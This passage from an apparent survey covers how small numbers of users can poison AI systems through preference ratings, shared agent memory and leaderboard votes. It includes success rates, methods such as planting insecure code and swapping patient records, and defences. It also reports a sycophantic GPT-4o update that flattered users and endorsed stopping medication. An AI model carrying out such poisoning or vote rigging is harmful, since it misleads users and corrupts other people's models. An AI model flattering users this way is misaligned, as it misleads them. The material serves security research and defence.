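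They then tested the model in two ways. In a forced-choice test, the model had to choose between a true statement and a false one, or between secure and insecure code. In an open-ended test, it answered a plain question in its own words, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer showed the planted behaviour. The researchers checked a sample of GPT-4o's judgments by hand and agreed with all of them.

| Planted behaviour | Forced choice before | Forced choice after | Open-ended answers after |
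|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 5% | 51% or 65% | Largely failed |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | Largely failed |
| Insecure code | | 53% | 60% |

For the invented animals, the 65% figure comes from prompts that also contained the question the researchers later used to test the model, and the 51% figure comes from prompts without it. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test barely changed in any of these experiments.

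These results show that preference training can affect a model's factual claims as well as its style. The loss depends on the probability of the whole answer, so a like strengthens a factual claim the same way it strengthens a friendly tone. To find the most the method could teach, the researchers dropped the restriction on the attacker and put plain questions with false answers directly in the training data. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of forced-choice tests and stated it in 93% of open-ended ones. Preference training can evidently teach a false fact very well if someone controls the training examples. The harder step for an ordinary user is getting the model to apply what it learned from an artificial prompt to a natural question.

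### How far honest ratings dilute the attack

Using the false financial news, the researchers varied the numbers of poisoned and ordinary ratings. About 100 poisoned ratings were enough for a statistically significant effect in the forced-choice test. When they mixed 100 poisoned ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. They conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned ratings, as Souly and colleagues found for poisoned documents.

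Their explanation is that the poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and so don't counteract them. That is plausible for an invented animal, which nobody else will ask about, but less convincing for interest rates, since a popular chatbot presumably receives many honest ratings on that subject. Users who knew the real rate would also dislike the false answer when they saw it, and those dislikes would count against it in the next round of training. Honest ratings would do less to counteract insecure code, because both versions of the program do what the user asked, and someone who doesn't notice the missing check has no reason to rate the insecure one lower.

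Hillel and colleagues think their 34% starting point made the test harder, since the attack had to overcome a model that was already giving unreliable answers. It could equally have made the attack easier, because a model that already picks the false headline a third of the time is closer to undecided than one that picks it 5% of the time. The forced-choice rate rose by similar amounts for the headlines (47 points) and the animals (46 to 60 points).

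### Picking a false statement and volunteering one

The forced-choice test closely resembles the attack. In both, the model chooses between a true sentence and a false one. A model could learn to choose the false sentence whenever it is given the pair, without ever stating it in answer to an ordinary question.

The open-ended results suggest that this is mostly what happened with the invented animals and the financial news. The researchers tried datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 ratings, with 10%, 30% or 40% of them poisoned. The model went back to its original answers in every combination, even with 2,000 poisoned ratings out of 5,000. In a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, false claims appeared in 16% of answers. The researchers infer from this that enough ratings would eventually succeed, but one preliminary run is weak evidence, and an ordinary user is unlikely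 to supply half of all the ratings.

For the open-ended tests, the researchers cut the learning rate to a fifth of the value used for the forced-choice tests and made three passes over the data instead of one, because the models were otherwise liable to collapse. Gentler training may therefore explain some of the gap between the two tests. The forced-choice figures also come from settings that a developer might have to avoid in a chatbot that must write fluent answers. But gentler training can't fully explain the failures, since the insecure code appeared in 60% of open-ended answers with 200 poisoned ratings.

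The insecure code is the most worrying result because the model produced it in the form a programmer would encounter. The researchers suggest that reinforcing something a model can already do is easier than teaching it that a new thing exists. Zephyr's training data presumably included plenty of code that skips this check, so the ratings only had to make the model skip it more often. Insecure code would also suit a patient attacker better than false news, because developers update their models only periodically. A rumour about today's share prices is worthless by the time the next version comes out, while a weakness in code may remain useful for years.

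The training method matters too. When the researchers used DPO instead of KTO on the same prompts and answers, they reported poisoned choices of 11% in the forced-choice test and 5% in open-ended answers. They call this comparable to KTO, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%, and it is unclear from their wording whether 11% is the rate after training or the increase. When Fu and colleagues poisoned preference data to make models less helpful or less harmless, the most resistant method they tested was IPO, a relative of DPO. DPO and IPO learn from pairs of answers, so a developer who has only thumbs clicks would first have to build pairs from them.

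### What "one user" means

According to Hillel and colleagues, a single user could carry out the attack. That user would have to give hundreds of ratings, most of them about the same subject. In the experiments, the researchers used scripts to assemble the prompts, answers and ratings into training data instead of having a real person submit the ratings. They did not test the attack on a commercial system, which may have protections that outsiders can't see. They reported the weakness to the major providers.

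A limit on ratings per person would slow the attack. One hundred ratings spread over a month is three or four a day, which might not stand out from the activity of an enthusiastic user. A limit on each person's ratings on a single subject would be stricter, but the developer would need to recognise when differently worded prompts concern the same subject. Anthropic would have to apply either limit before it unlinks the feedback from users' identities.

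Having one person write the prompt and another judge the answer, as Rando and Tramèr suggest for paid annotators, would help more. But user feedback cannot work that way, because the person who rates the answer is nearly always the one who asked the question.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings do reach commercial models, and OpenAI has said that they helped change one in a way the company did not want. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model markedly sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists replies that users reported, including one that endorsed a person's decision to stop taking their medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

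According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately. They included an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changes involving ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher training data. OpenAI believed that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

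Ratings could affect whether OpenAI released the model as well as how it trained it. Before a release, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they use the product. Those users appeared to like the update. Some of the company's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to weigh against the favourable results, and it released the update.

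Many honest users mildly preferred agreement, and training turned that preference into a strong tendency without anyone attacking the model. The episode is good evidence that thumbs ratings in bulk can help shift a production model, although OpenAI called its account an early assessment and did not measure the effect of the ratings on their own. It is weak evidence about what one person can do, because a single user's ratings would be a tiny share of the evidence on whether people like flattery but might be all the evidence on an invented animal.

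*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) infers from OpenAI's account that the company trained a reward model to predict whether a user would click thumbs up or thumbs down. If so, an attacker's ratings would affect the chatbot through the reward model, whereas in the experiments on Zephyr the ratings trained the chatbot directly. As with poisoned annotator labels, the reward model could reward only those false answers that the chatbot wrote by itself. A chatbot with no training data about an invented animal will almost never describe it in reply to a plain question, unless the developer reuses the attacker's prompts when training the chatbot with the reward model. But a chatbot may sometimes write insecure code without any encouragement, and the reward model could then make it more frequent.

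Commercial training can sometimes spread the effect of a small incentive well beyond its intended setting. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the investigation traced the habit to a feature that lets users choose ChatGPT's personality. OpenAI's own training choices created the incentive, so the case isn't evidence about user ratings. It does show that a narrow habit can grow over several versions of a production model without lowering any test score, and a successful attack through ratings would look the same from inside the company.

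### What developers do with the ratings

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account a few days later, it added tests for sycophancy and committed to holding back a release when there are concerns about the model's behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward. He would use them only to assess a model.

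The new tests should catch another general change in personality, but they would probably miss a false answer to one unusual question, since nobody would think to ask it. OpenAI did not say in that account whether it limits how many ratings it uses from one person or filters out ratings that follow peculiar prompts. The prompts in the Zephyr experiments were recognisably peculiar, so a filter might remove many of them, though an attacker could look for a less obvious wording. Mixing several wordings did not weaken the attack in the experiments, and in open-ended tests it worked slightly better than using one.

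A developer can also learn from ratings without training on them directly. *Fanar* (2025), a report on an Arabic chatbot, describes a group of about 130 regular testers, of whom 60 to 90 were active on a given day. They could mark an answer as liked, disliked or great, and had to choose a reason for a dislike, such as a factual error or a cultural mismatch. The developers used the complaints to trace faults to their sources and to improve the filtering of their training data. Each active tester made up more than 1% of the people active that day, a far larger share than any one ChatGPT user does. But a malicious tester would first have had to convince a developer that something was wrong with the data.

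## What happens when a system learns directly from conversation?

Documents and ratings affect a chatbot only when its developer next trains it, and the developer can inspect them first. Some systems skip that step, so one user's words can change what other people receive within a day, or on the next request.

### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to Fortune (2016), the company promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Walker (2016) reported in Reason magazine that by the next day Tay was praising Hitler and Microsoft had halted the project.

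In a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. The company had built filters and stress-tested Tay before launch, but admitted overlooking this particular attack. It did not say how many people took part or, as PCWorld noted, how the attack worked.

Many of Tay's worst posts required no learning. If a user told it to "repeat after me", it posted whatever came next. According to a report carried by Zeus News at the time, a search of Tay's more than 96,000 tweets found that many of the nastiest were copies of this kind. This gave a user complete control over one public post but did not necessarily change what Tay told the next person. PCWorld reported a widespread belief that Tay also added the repeated phrases to its vocabulary, but Microsoft did not confirm this.

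Other offensive replies were not copies of the user's message. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* discusses one in which a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened and Tay answered that it was made up. Tay may have learned this from other users that day, or from the public data Microsoft had used to build it. Settling the matter would require comparing Tay with a copy that never received the group's messages, and Microsoft published no such comparison. The flyingpenguin blog post *Repeat After Me* argues that learning was not to blame, and that Microsoft had left in a repeating rule from an older open-source chatbot library. That is an outsider's inference, and it explains the copied posts better than the Holocaust answer.

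Tay therefore shows that a group can make a public chatbot post vile things within a day, but it is poor evidence of how quickly such a group can change what a chatbot has learned.

### Telling helpers from trolls

In 2022 Meta publicly released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot meant to keep improving through its conversations. Paid reviewers judged 31% of users' messages to be poor quality. They judged 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examines how a developer could use such a mixture to improve a chatbot without teaching it to copy the trolls.

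In their main experiments, the researchers simulated users by taking messages that paid workers had already labelled as safe or unsafe and assigning about ten to each invented person. Half were helpers, who labelled every message correctly. The other half were trolls, who in the standard case gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all labels were wrong. The researchers then trained a small model on 200 messages to recognise unsafe language and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled ones.

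The researchers looked for bad labels by dividing the training data into parts and checking each part with a model trained on the others. They could then discard every message whose label differed from the model's prediction, everything from users whose labels differed too often, or both. The table shows the final model's error rate, which was 4% without any trolls.

| Filter | Trolls who reverse 80% of labels | Trolls who mark everything safe | Trolls who send only subtle unsafe messages, marked safe |
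|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Discard suspicious messages | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Discard suspicious users | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Discard both | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Perfect knowledge of the trolls | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that methods which take the user into account work best. The figures support this for the combined filter, but discarding whole users did worse than discarding messages against the standard trolls, because it also threw away their correct labels. A gentler method gives each message a blended score:

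*score = α × (the message's own score) + (1 − α) × (average score of the user's other messages)*

Suppose a message scores 0.6 for trustworthiness but the same person's other messages average 0.2. With *α* at 0.5, the blended score is 0.4, so a message that looked acceptable by itself may fall below the cut-off. This method reduced the error rate against the standard trolls to 15%.

All these filters removed some good data. Against the standard trolls, 46% of the combined filter's removals were false alarms. Every filter in the table did worse than no filter against trolls who sent only subtle unsafe messages and labelled them safe. Ju and colleagues suspect that the model had no correctly labelled examples of such messages to learn from. Discarding suspicious users gave the worst result, 38%, even though everything it removed in that case came from trolls, so mistakenly removing honest users'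 data can't fully explain the failure.

The researchers also tested the blended score on 527 real messages from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations, where it identified bad messages more accurately than scoring each message separately. They did not retrain BlenderBot 3 on the filtered data, so the effect on the chatbot itself is unknown. Scoring users requires a lasting link between a person and their messages, and a troll who opens a new account for each message has no history to judge.

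### How a stored record reaches another user

Newer assistants can pass one user's words to another without any training, so the model's weights stay the same. An agent with a memory saves the request and the steps it took for each finished job. When a new request arrives, the software compares it with the stored requests and copies the most similar records into the prompt as examples. If hospital staff share one memory, a record that one person created can shape the answer to a colleague's question moments later.

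Only a few records reach the prompt, however many the memory holds. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on three agents that retrieved three, four or five records. False records therefore don't have to outnumber all the honest ones, and the same is true of fake profiles in a nearest-neighbour recommender.

Dong and colleagues assumed an attacker who, like an ordinary user, can send requests but can't edit the memory or anyone else's messages. The attacker words the requests so that the agent itself writes misleading records. In one test, the attacker tried to make the agent give patient B's data to anyone who later asked about patient A. In the others, the attacker tried to swap one medication for another, steer shoppers to a different product, or change the answers to exam questions containing a chosen term.

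| Agent and model | Intended effect | Requests that produced a misleading record | Later requests answered as the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records, GPT-4 | Wrong patient | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Medical records, GPT-4 | Wrong medication | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4 | Different product | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | Different product | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam questions, GPT-4 | Wrong answer | 100% | 68.9% |
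| Exam questions, GPT-4o | Wrong answer | 100% | 68.9% |

The agents' performance on unrelated requests fell by less than two percentage points, except on the exam questions, where it fell by ten. The shopping agent kept only records that the user had approved, but this gave no protection because the attacker was the user who approved the misleading records.

The agents' memories started nearly empty, with four honest records for the medical agent and none for the others. For each target, the researchers mixed 10 or 15 attack requests with 30 or 50 unrelated honest ones. They also submitted each attack request in several versions, so the attacker may have made about 75 submissions to the medical agent, compared with 50 from honest users. Attackers would rarely account for so large a share of the submissions to a busy shared memory.

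### Memories that already hold honest records

Dong and colleagues increased the number of honest requests from 25 to 100 while keeping the attack the same. The success rate of the patient-swapping attack fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but that of the medication attack fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and that of the shopping attack barely changed. They suggest that questions about patients are short and similar, so honest records about other patients can displace the false ones.

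In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested how honest records in an agent's memory affect an attack. They tried 50 wordings of the attack on a medical agent, using one pair of patients and one question. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. Adding six honest records, only two of them about the targeted patient, cut these rates to 6.67% and zero, respectively.

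When the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, and the attacker submitted four requests instead of two, success rose again to 38% and 27%. The false records also seem to have looked less like ordinary requests than Dong and colleagues' records did, which would have made them easier to displace.

Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system with millions of records would be much harder to attack. That is true for a patient with a long history, but records about other people offer far less protection. A new patient has few records or none, like a new film with no ratings.

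Two other experiments measured poisoning in memories that already held much honest material, though neither attacked a memory shared by several users. *Membrane* (2026) describes a store of examples that helps a guard program decide which requests to refuse. After 80 clean entries, the researchers added poisoned ones at a rate of up to 20%. Harmful requests succeeded only slightly more often, rising from 2.1% to 2.5%, while wrongful refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. The software seldom retrieved the poisoned entries, and a checking step removed at least a third of those it did retrieve.

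Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, filled an agent's private memory with about 48 honest conversations and then planted one malicious text in something the agent read while working. They ran this test 124 times on each of five memory systems. The text influenced at most 5.3% of the later tasks. But each run contained many tasks, and in the most vulnerable system, 45% of runs had at least one task that went wrong. Letta had no such runs, although it had been among the most vulnerable systems when its memory started empty.

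### Keeping bad records out

Filters that judge each record have performed unevenly. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag requests that might carry any risk. It caught 123 of 135 attacks on patient records but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests. On the shopping agent, it caught 53 of 135 attacks. Sunil and colleagues had a model give every new record a trust score. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 candidates, which left the memory empty, while Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 of 151 with the highest possible score, including 54 malicious ones.

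Giving every user a separate memory stops this kind of influence unless the attacker takes over the victim's account. Consumer chatbots generally keep users' memories separate. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports tests in which ChatGPT and Claude each stored a planted memory in 24 of 25 attempts. That is worrying for the account's owner, but it does not change the responses other users receive. Dong and colleagues cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example of shared memory. That setting lets OpenAI use people's content for training, which is a slower way to influence other users' responses.

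Separate memories also prevent users from benefiting from one another's experience, which is the reason for sharing memory. The design in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) shares records of how to do a task but keeps personal preferences separate. This would stop one person's preferences from affecting another's results, but it would still allow a false record of how to look up a patient to be shared. Honest users can cause similar problems by accident, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call unintentional cross-user contamination in *No Attacker Needed*.

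### Memory compared with weights

| | Shared memory | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | From the next similar request | From the next trained version |
| Amount used in experiments | 10 to 15 attack requests, each in several versions | About 100 ratings, or 250 documents, for the easiest effects |
| Reach | People who use the same memory and make a similar request | Everyone who uses the model and raises the subject or trigger |
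| Removal | Delete the record and anything derived from it | Retrain, or return to an earlier version |

The amounts are not directly comparable, because the experiments planted different behaviours. The larger difference is that a poisoned document has to have an effect that lasts while the model trains on billions of other words, whereas a poisoned record only has to be among the few most similar to a request for the model to read it in full. Memory is therefore the easier target for someone who wants to mislead one hospital's staff about one patient, but it is of little use to someone who wants to change a chatbot for the whole public.

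An operator can read an agent's memory, search it and record who wrote each entry, but can't do any of this with a model's weights. Deleting a false entry may not remove the falsehood, though, because an agent that acted on it may have written a new entry that describes what it did and repeats the falsehood. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang and colleagues traced this in memories that started empty. With one system, 63% of the retrievals that contained malicious material included an entry from a later session, which would have remained if the operator had deleted only the original.

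Developers can quickly return to an earlier version of a model once someone notices a problem, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update. But this also removes everything else the new version had learned, and it works only if the earlier version is unaffected. A backdoor planted during pretraining may be present in every version built on the same base model.

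## How many votes change a public ranking of AI models?

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, is a good place to measure how well honest votes protect a public ranking. Its operators have published about 1.7 million votes and their scoring method, so researchers can add false votes to a copy of the data and recompute the ranking.

### From votes to scores

The site chooses which two models appear and hides their names until the visitor has voted. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad.

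Ranking models by the share of comparisons they win would favour those that had met weak opponents. The operators instead give each model a Bradley-Terry score *R* on the Elo scale, familiar from chess:

*probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))*

This is the formula that reward models use, with the scores multiplied by about 174. A model 10 points ahead should win 51.4% of comparisons, and one 100 points ahead should win 64%. The software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Only the differences between scores matter, so the operators fix one model's score at 1,114 and measure the others relative to it.

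### How many false votes reverse a close result

With only two models, the best-fitting gap is

*gap = 174 × ln(A's wins / B's wins)*.

If A wins 5,100 of 10,000 votes, the gap is 174 × ln(5,100/4,900), or about 7 points. An attacker who adds 201 votes for B puts it ahead by 5,101 to 5,100. Other splits give these results:

| Honest votes | Split | Gap (points) | False votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
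| 10,000 | 5,100 to 4,900 | 7 | 201 |
| 100,000 | 51,000 to 49,000 | 7 | 2,001 |
| 100,000 | 50,100 to 49,900 | 0.7 | 201 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 to 4,000 | 70 | 2,001 |

For a given split of honest votes between models, the number of false votes needed to change the ranking grows in proportion to the number of honest votes. By contrast, researchers found that adding clean text made little difference to the effect of 250 poisoned documents.

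The protection is weaker when voters have no real preference. Chance then decides which model leads, and the lead is typically about 80 votes after 10,000 and 250 after 100,000. The attacker still needs more votes as the total grows, but the share of the total needed falls from about 0.8% to 0.25%.

### Recognising a model by its reply

An attacker has to identify the target model's reply before voting for it. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers could do this despite the Arena's anonymity. Asking a model who it is often reveals its family, but the operators discard votes when a reply names the model. They therefore sent the same prompts to 22 models many times and trained a simple classifier on the words in the replies. With the best prompts, the classifier distinguished the target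 from other models with over 95% accuracy in most cases. Using reply length alone gave about 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Collecting all the replies cost at most $440.

When the classifier identifies the target on the Arena, it would be wrong more often than the 95% suggests, because half the replies in the test came from the target. If 129 models are chosen evenly, each appears in about one comparison in 65. A classifier that wrongly recognises the target 5% of the time would raise at least three false alarms for every real appearance. These mistakes seem to hinder the attack only slightly, probably because the misplaced votes are spread over many other models. In a simulation that raised a low-ranked model by 50 places, reducing the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 90% increased the votes needed only from 1,246 to 1,383.

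### Simulated attacks on real voting records

Huang, Nasr and colleagues simulated an attacker who votes for the target model when the classifier identifies it and otherwise abstains. They counted votes separately from interactions, which include every prompt the attacker submits, even if no vote follows. Their data contained 1,670,250 votes from 477,322 users.

| Target model | Votes it already had | Change in rank | Attacker's votes | Attacker's interactions |
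|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 20,071 | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 77,509 | 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 2,443 | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The 696 votes that lifted Gemini to first place equal only 3.5% of the votes it already had, but finding 696 comparisons that included Gemini took 45,000 interactions. The average user in these records cast 3.5 votes, so one account that made thousands of requests would stand out.

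Low-ranked models needed about 30% as many false votes as high-ranked ones to climb a few places. Huang, Nasr and colleagues attribute this to low-ranked models having fewer honest votes, which fits the two-model calculation. But the gaps between neighbouring scores also matter, and the simulations did not vary these gaps separately from the number of honest votes.

A newly released model is easier to promote because the platform shows it more often. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) reports that in a sample of 100 comparisons from October 2024, two closely related models supplied 20% of the replies two days before their release. A model that supplies 10% of replies appears in about a fifth of comparisons, so an attacker could find 696 comparisons that include it in about 3,500 interactions instead of 45,000. A new model is also easier to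 promote because it has few honest votes at first. Later honest votes would reduce the attack's effect, but the developer may already have advertised the result by then.

### Votes between two other models

An attacker can also help the target model by voting in comparisons that don't include it, because the Bradley-Terry method links all the models' scores through their shared opponents (Min, Pang and colleagues, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, 2025).

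Suppose that target T and its rival R have never met, and that these are the only votes:

| Comparison | Result | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| T against C | 600 to 400 | T leads by 70.4 |
| C against D | 500 to 500 | Equal |
| R against D | 610 to 390 | R leads by 77.7 |

C and D have equal scores, so R is about 7 points ahead of T. If an attacker adds 22 votes for C over D, C's score rises 7.5 points above D's. T's record against C hasn't changed, so T's score rises with C's, and T overtakes R. Getting T past R by voting for T directly against C would have taken 26 votes. On the Arena, each model has met many others, so one vote between C and D would move T much less.

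Using about 1.7 million real votes, Min and colleagues simulated attackers who identify both models in every comparison and choose the vote that most helps the target model. They compared this method with voting only when the target appears. The table shows the average number of places gained by models that started around 92nd.

| Comparisons the attacker opened | Voting only for the target | Voting in every comparison |
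|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 21–22 |

The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the models' names. When they hid the names in half the comparisons, 20,000 votes raised the target only four to six places. The method still raised the target five or six places when the target never appeared.

Min and colleagues claim in their abstract that hundreds of votes can improve a model's ranking. But the smallest number of votes in their tables is 5,000, or about 1,000 per place gained in a crowded part of the ranking. Their counts are also easy to misread when compared with those of Huang, Nasr and colleagues, who use "interactions" for what Min and colleagues call "votes".

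Leading models gained less. With 20,000 votes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from fifth to fourth and GPT-4o mini stayed in fourth. The 22 models gained about two places on average, compared with one for the simpler method. Voting in every comparison therefore makes an attack more efficient, but a few hundred votes would not generally move a model to the top.

### Votes removed with hindsight

The two votes whose removal changed Chatbot Arena's leader are a different kind of evidence, because Huang, Shen and colleagues did not simulate an attacker who adds votes. They applied the same search to other rankings:

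| Comparisons | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, judged by a language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena, human voters | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is steadier because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. That is plausible, but MT-bench also compares only six models, so it has fewer close rivals. The outcome of a basketball game doesn't depend on a voter's taste or care, so the basketball result suggests that a ranking can depend on very few results simply because the top two competitors are nearly equal.

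Adding two votes would not have the same effect as removing these two. Both were surprising defeats, and a surprising result moves a Bradley-Terry score more than an expected one does. Surprising labels likewise have more effect on a reward model. If a model lost a comparison it had a 90% chance of winning, an attacker who couldn't delete that vote would need to add about nine wins to balance it.

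### Careless and undecided voters

Some visitors probably vote without reading the replies closely. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of such votes by replacing 10% of about 55,000 published votes with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five, and one did not move.

Random votes pull every result towards an even split, which narrows the gaps between models without favouring any of them. In the middle of a ranking, where scores are close, chance can then change the order. A careless voter is therefore less useful to a particular developer than an attacker who casts the same number of votes. The 10% figure is an assumption, because nobody knows what share of the Arena's voters are careless.

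Careful people also disagree. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear guidelines and no time limit for assessing answers to open-ended questions. Agreement among the students was very low, even when they compared a strong model with a weak one. An operator who removed every voter who disagreed with the majority would therefore lose many honest votes.

### What a high rank is worth

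Developers use good results to promote their models. Zhao and colleagues note that Google's chief scientist cited a high Arena rank as a sign of a release's success. Someone who had bet on which company would lead the ranking would also have a motive to rig it, and the change in first place would need to last only until the bet was settled. A high rank could also help a criminal spread a tampered model to unsuspecting users, as Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) warn in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*.

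A developer can also raise its model's ranking without casting any false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Arena let selected companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. The paper identifies 27 private versions that Meta tested in the period before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many results inflates the score even if every voter is honest. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 5 points. The highest-scoring one will appear about 10 points above its true strength, more than the 7-point gap that took 201 false votes to reverse. More votes after release would reduce this advantage if they counted towards the same score. Singh and colleagues recommend that the operators publish every result and limit how many versions each company can test.

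The votes and prompts can also change the models, because developers can train on this data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google had received 19.2% of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

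This gives ordinary voters some influence over future models, since a developer that trains on their choices will favour the kinds of answers they like. The study does not show that the trained model became better at other tasks. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena. They disclose this and say that their experience submitting models prompted the study.

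### How operators look for rigged votes

In January 2025, the Arena's operators said they were not aware of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. The statement appears in the study by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, which members of the Arena team helped write. The operators already used bot detection, limits on voting rates, tests for abnormal voters and a rule against heavily repeated prompts, and they were adding a login system. These measures make an attack harder, but one could still have gone undetected. In October 2024, an automated test by Zhao and colleagues got past the live site's bot detection, casting only tie votes to avoid distorting the ranking.

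A statistical test for abnormal voters starts with the probability that an honest person would cast each vote. If an account's votes have probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, the test calculates

*T = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)*.

A high value of *T* means the voting record is unlikely for an honest voter. The operator simulates many honest voters who see the same comparisons as the account, and flags the account if at most 1% of the simulated voters have a *T* at least as high.

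In simulations, this test caught attackers who always voted for the target but chose at random in other comparisons. It missed those who followed the public ranking whenever the target was absent, because their other votes looked normal. Huang, Nasr and colleagues therefore propose publishing slightly altered scores. An attacker who votes according to these scores will sometimes choose models that honest voters tend to rank lower. The operator knows the true scores and can look for this pattern. Larger alterations catch more attackers but make the public ranking less accurate. The leading models' scores are often so close that even a small alteration could change their order.

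Min and colleagues tried two other defences. The first temporarily ignored accounts that gave the same verdict many times in a row. This removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack, but an attacker can avoid it by varying their other votes. The second discarded votes against strong favourites. Even when it discarded every vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, attackers who voted in all comparisons still raised their model six or seven places. This rule would also distort honest results. If people prefer A to B 75% of the time, it would delete all the votes for B, and A would appear to win every time.

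Tests of individual accounts also work only if each account has cast enough votes. Suppose an account always votes for models that honest people choose 30% of the time. After three such votes it would pass the 1% test, because 2.7% of honest voters would do the same, but a fourth would get it flagged. An attacker could cast 696 votes from 232 accounts, with three votes each, but would still have to open about 190 comparisons per account to find the target, and the operators can count those too. Keeping each account to ten comparisons would take 4,500 accounts, so the attack depends heavily on how cheaply one person can obtain and run them.

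## How much does one person gain by posing as many?

An attacker needs extra accounts only if the operator limits what one account can do. Web crawlers set no such limit, so one person can supply 250 documents without an account. If a leaderboard or feedback system does limit each account, the attacker can get around the limit by opening more accounts, which researchers call a Sybil attack. A person with 900 accounts gets 900 people's allowance of votes or ratings, and of influence under differential privacy.

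### Why an operator cannot simply count people

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked how a computer that knows others only through their messages can tell whether two of them are really different. He made the defender's task easier by assuming that every message arrives and that cryptography stops an attacker from taking over someone else's identity. But the attacker can still invent new identities at will.

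Without a trusted authority, two identities can prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one computer could not do alone. For example, the system could give each identity a puzzle that takes a lot of computing to solve but very little to check. The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so an attacker with ten times that computer's power can pass as ten participants. If the system sets the puzzles at different times, the attacker can solve them one after another and create any number of identities.

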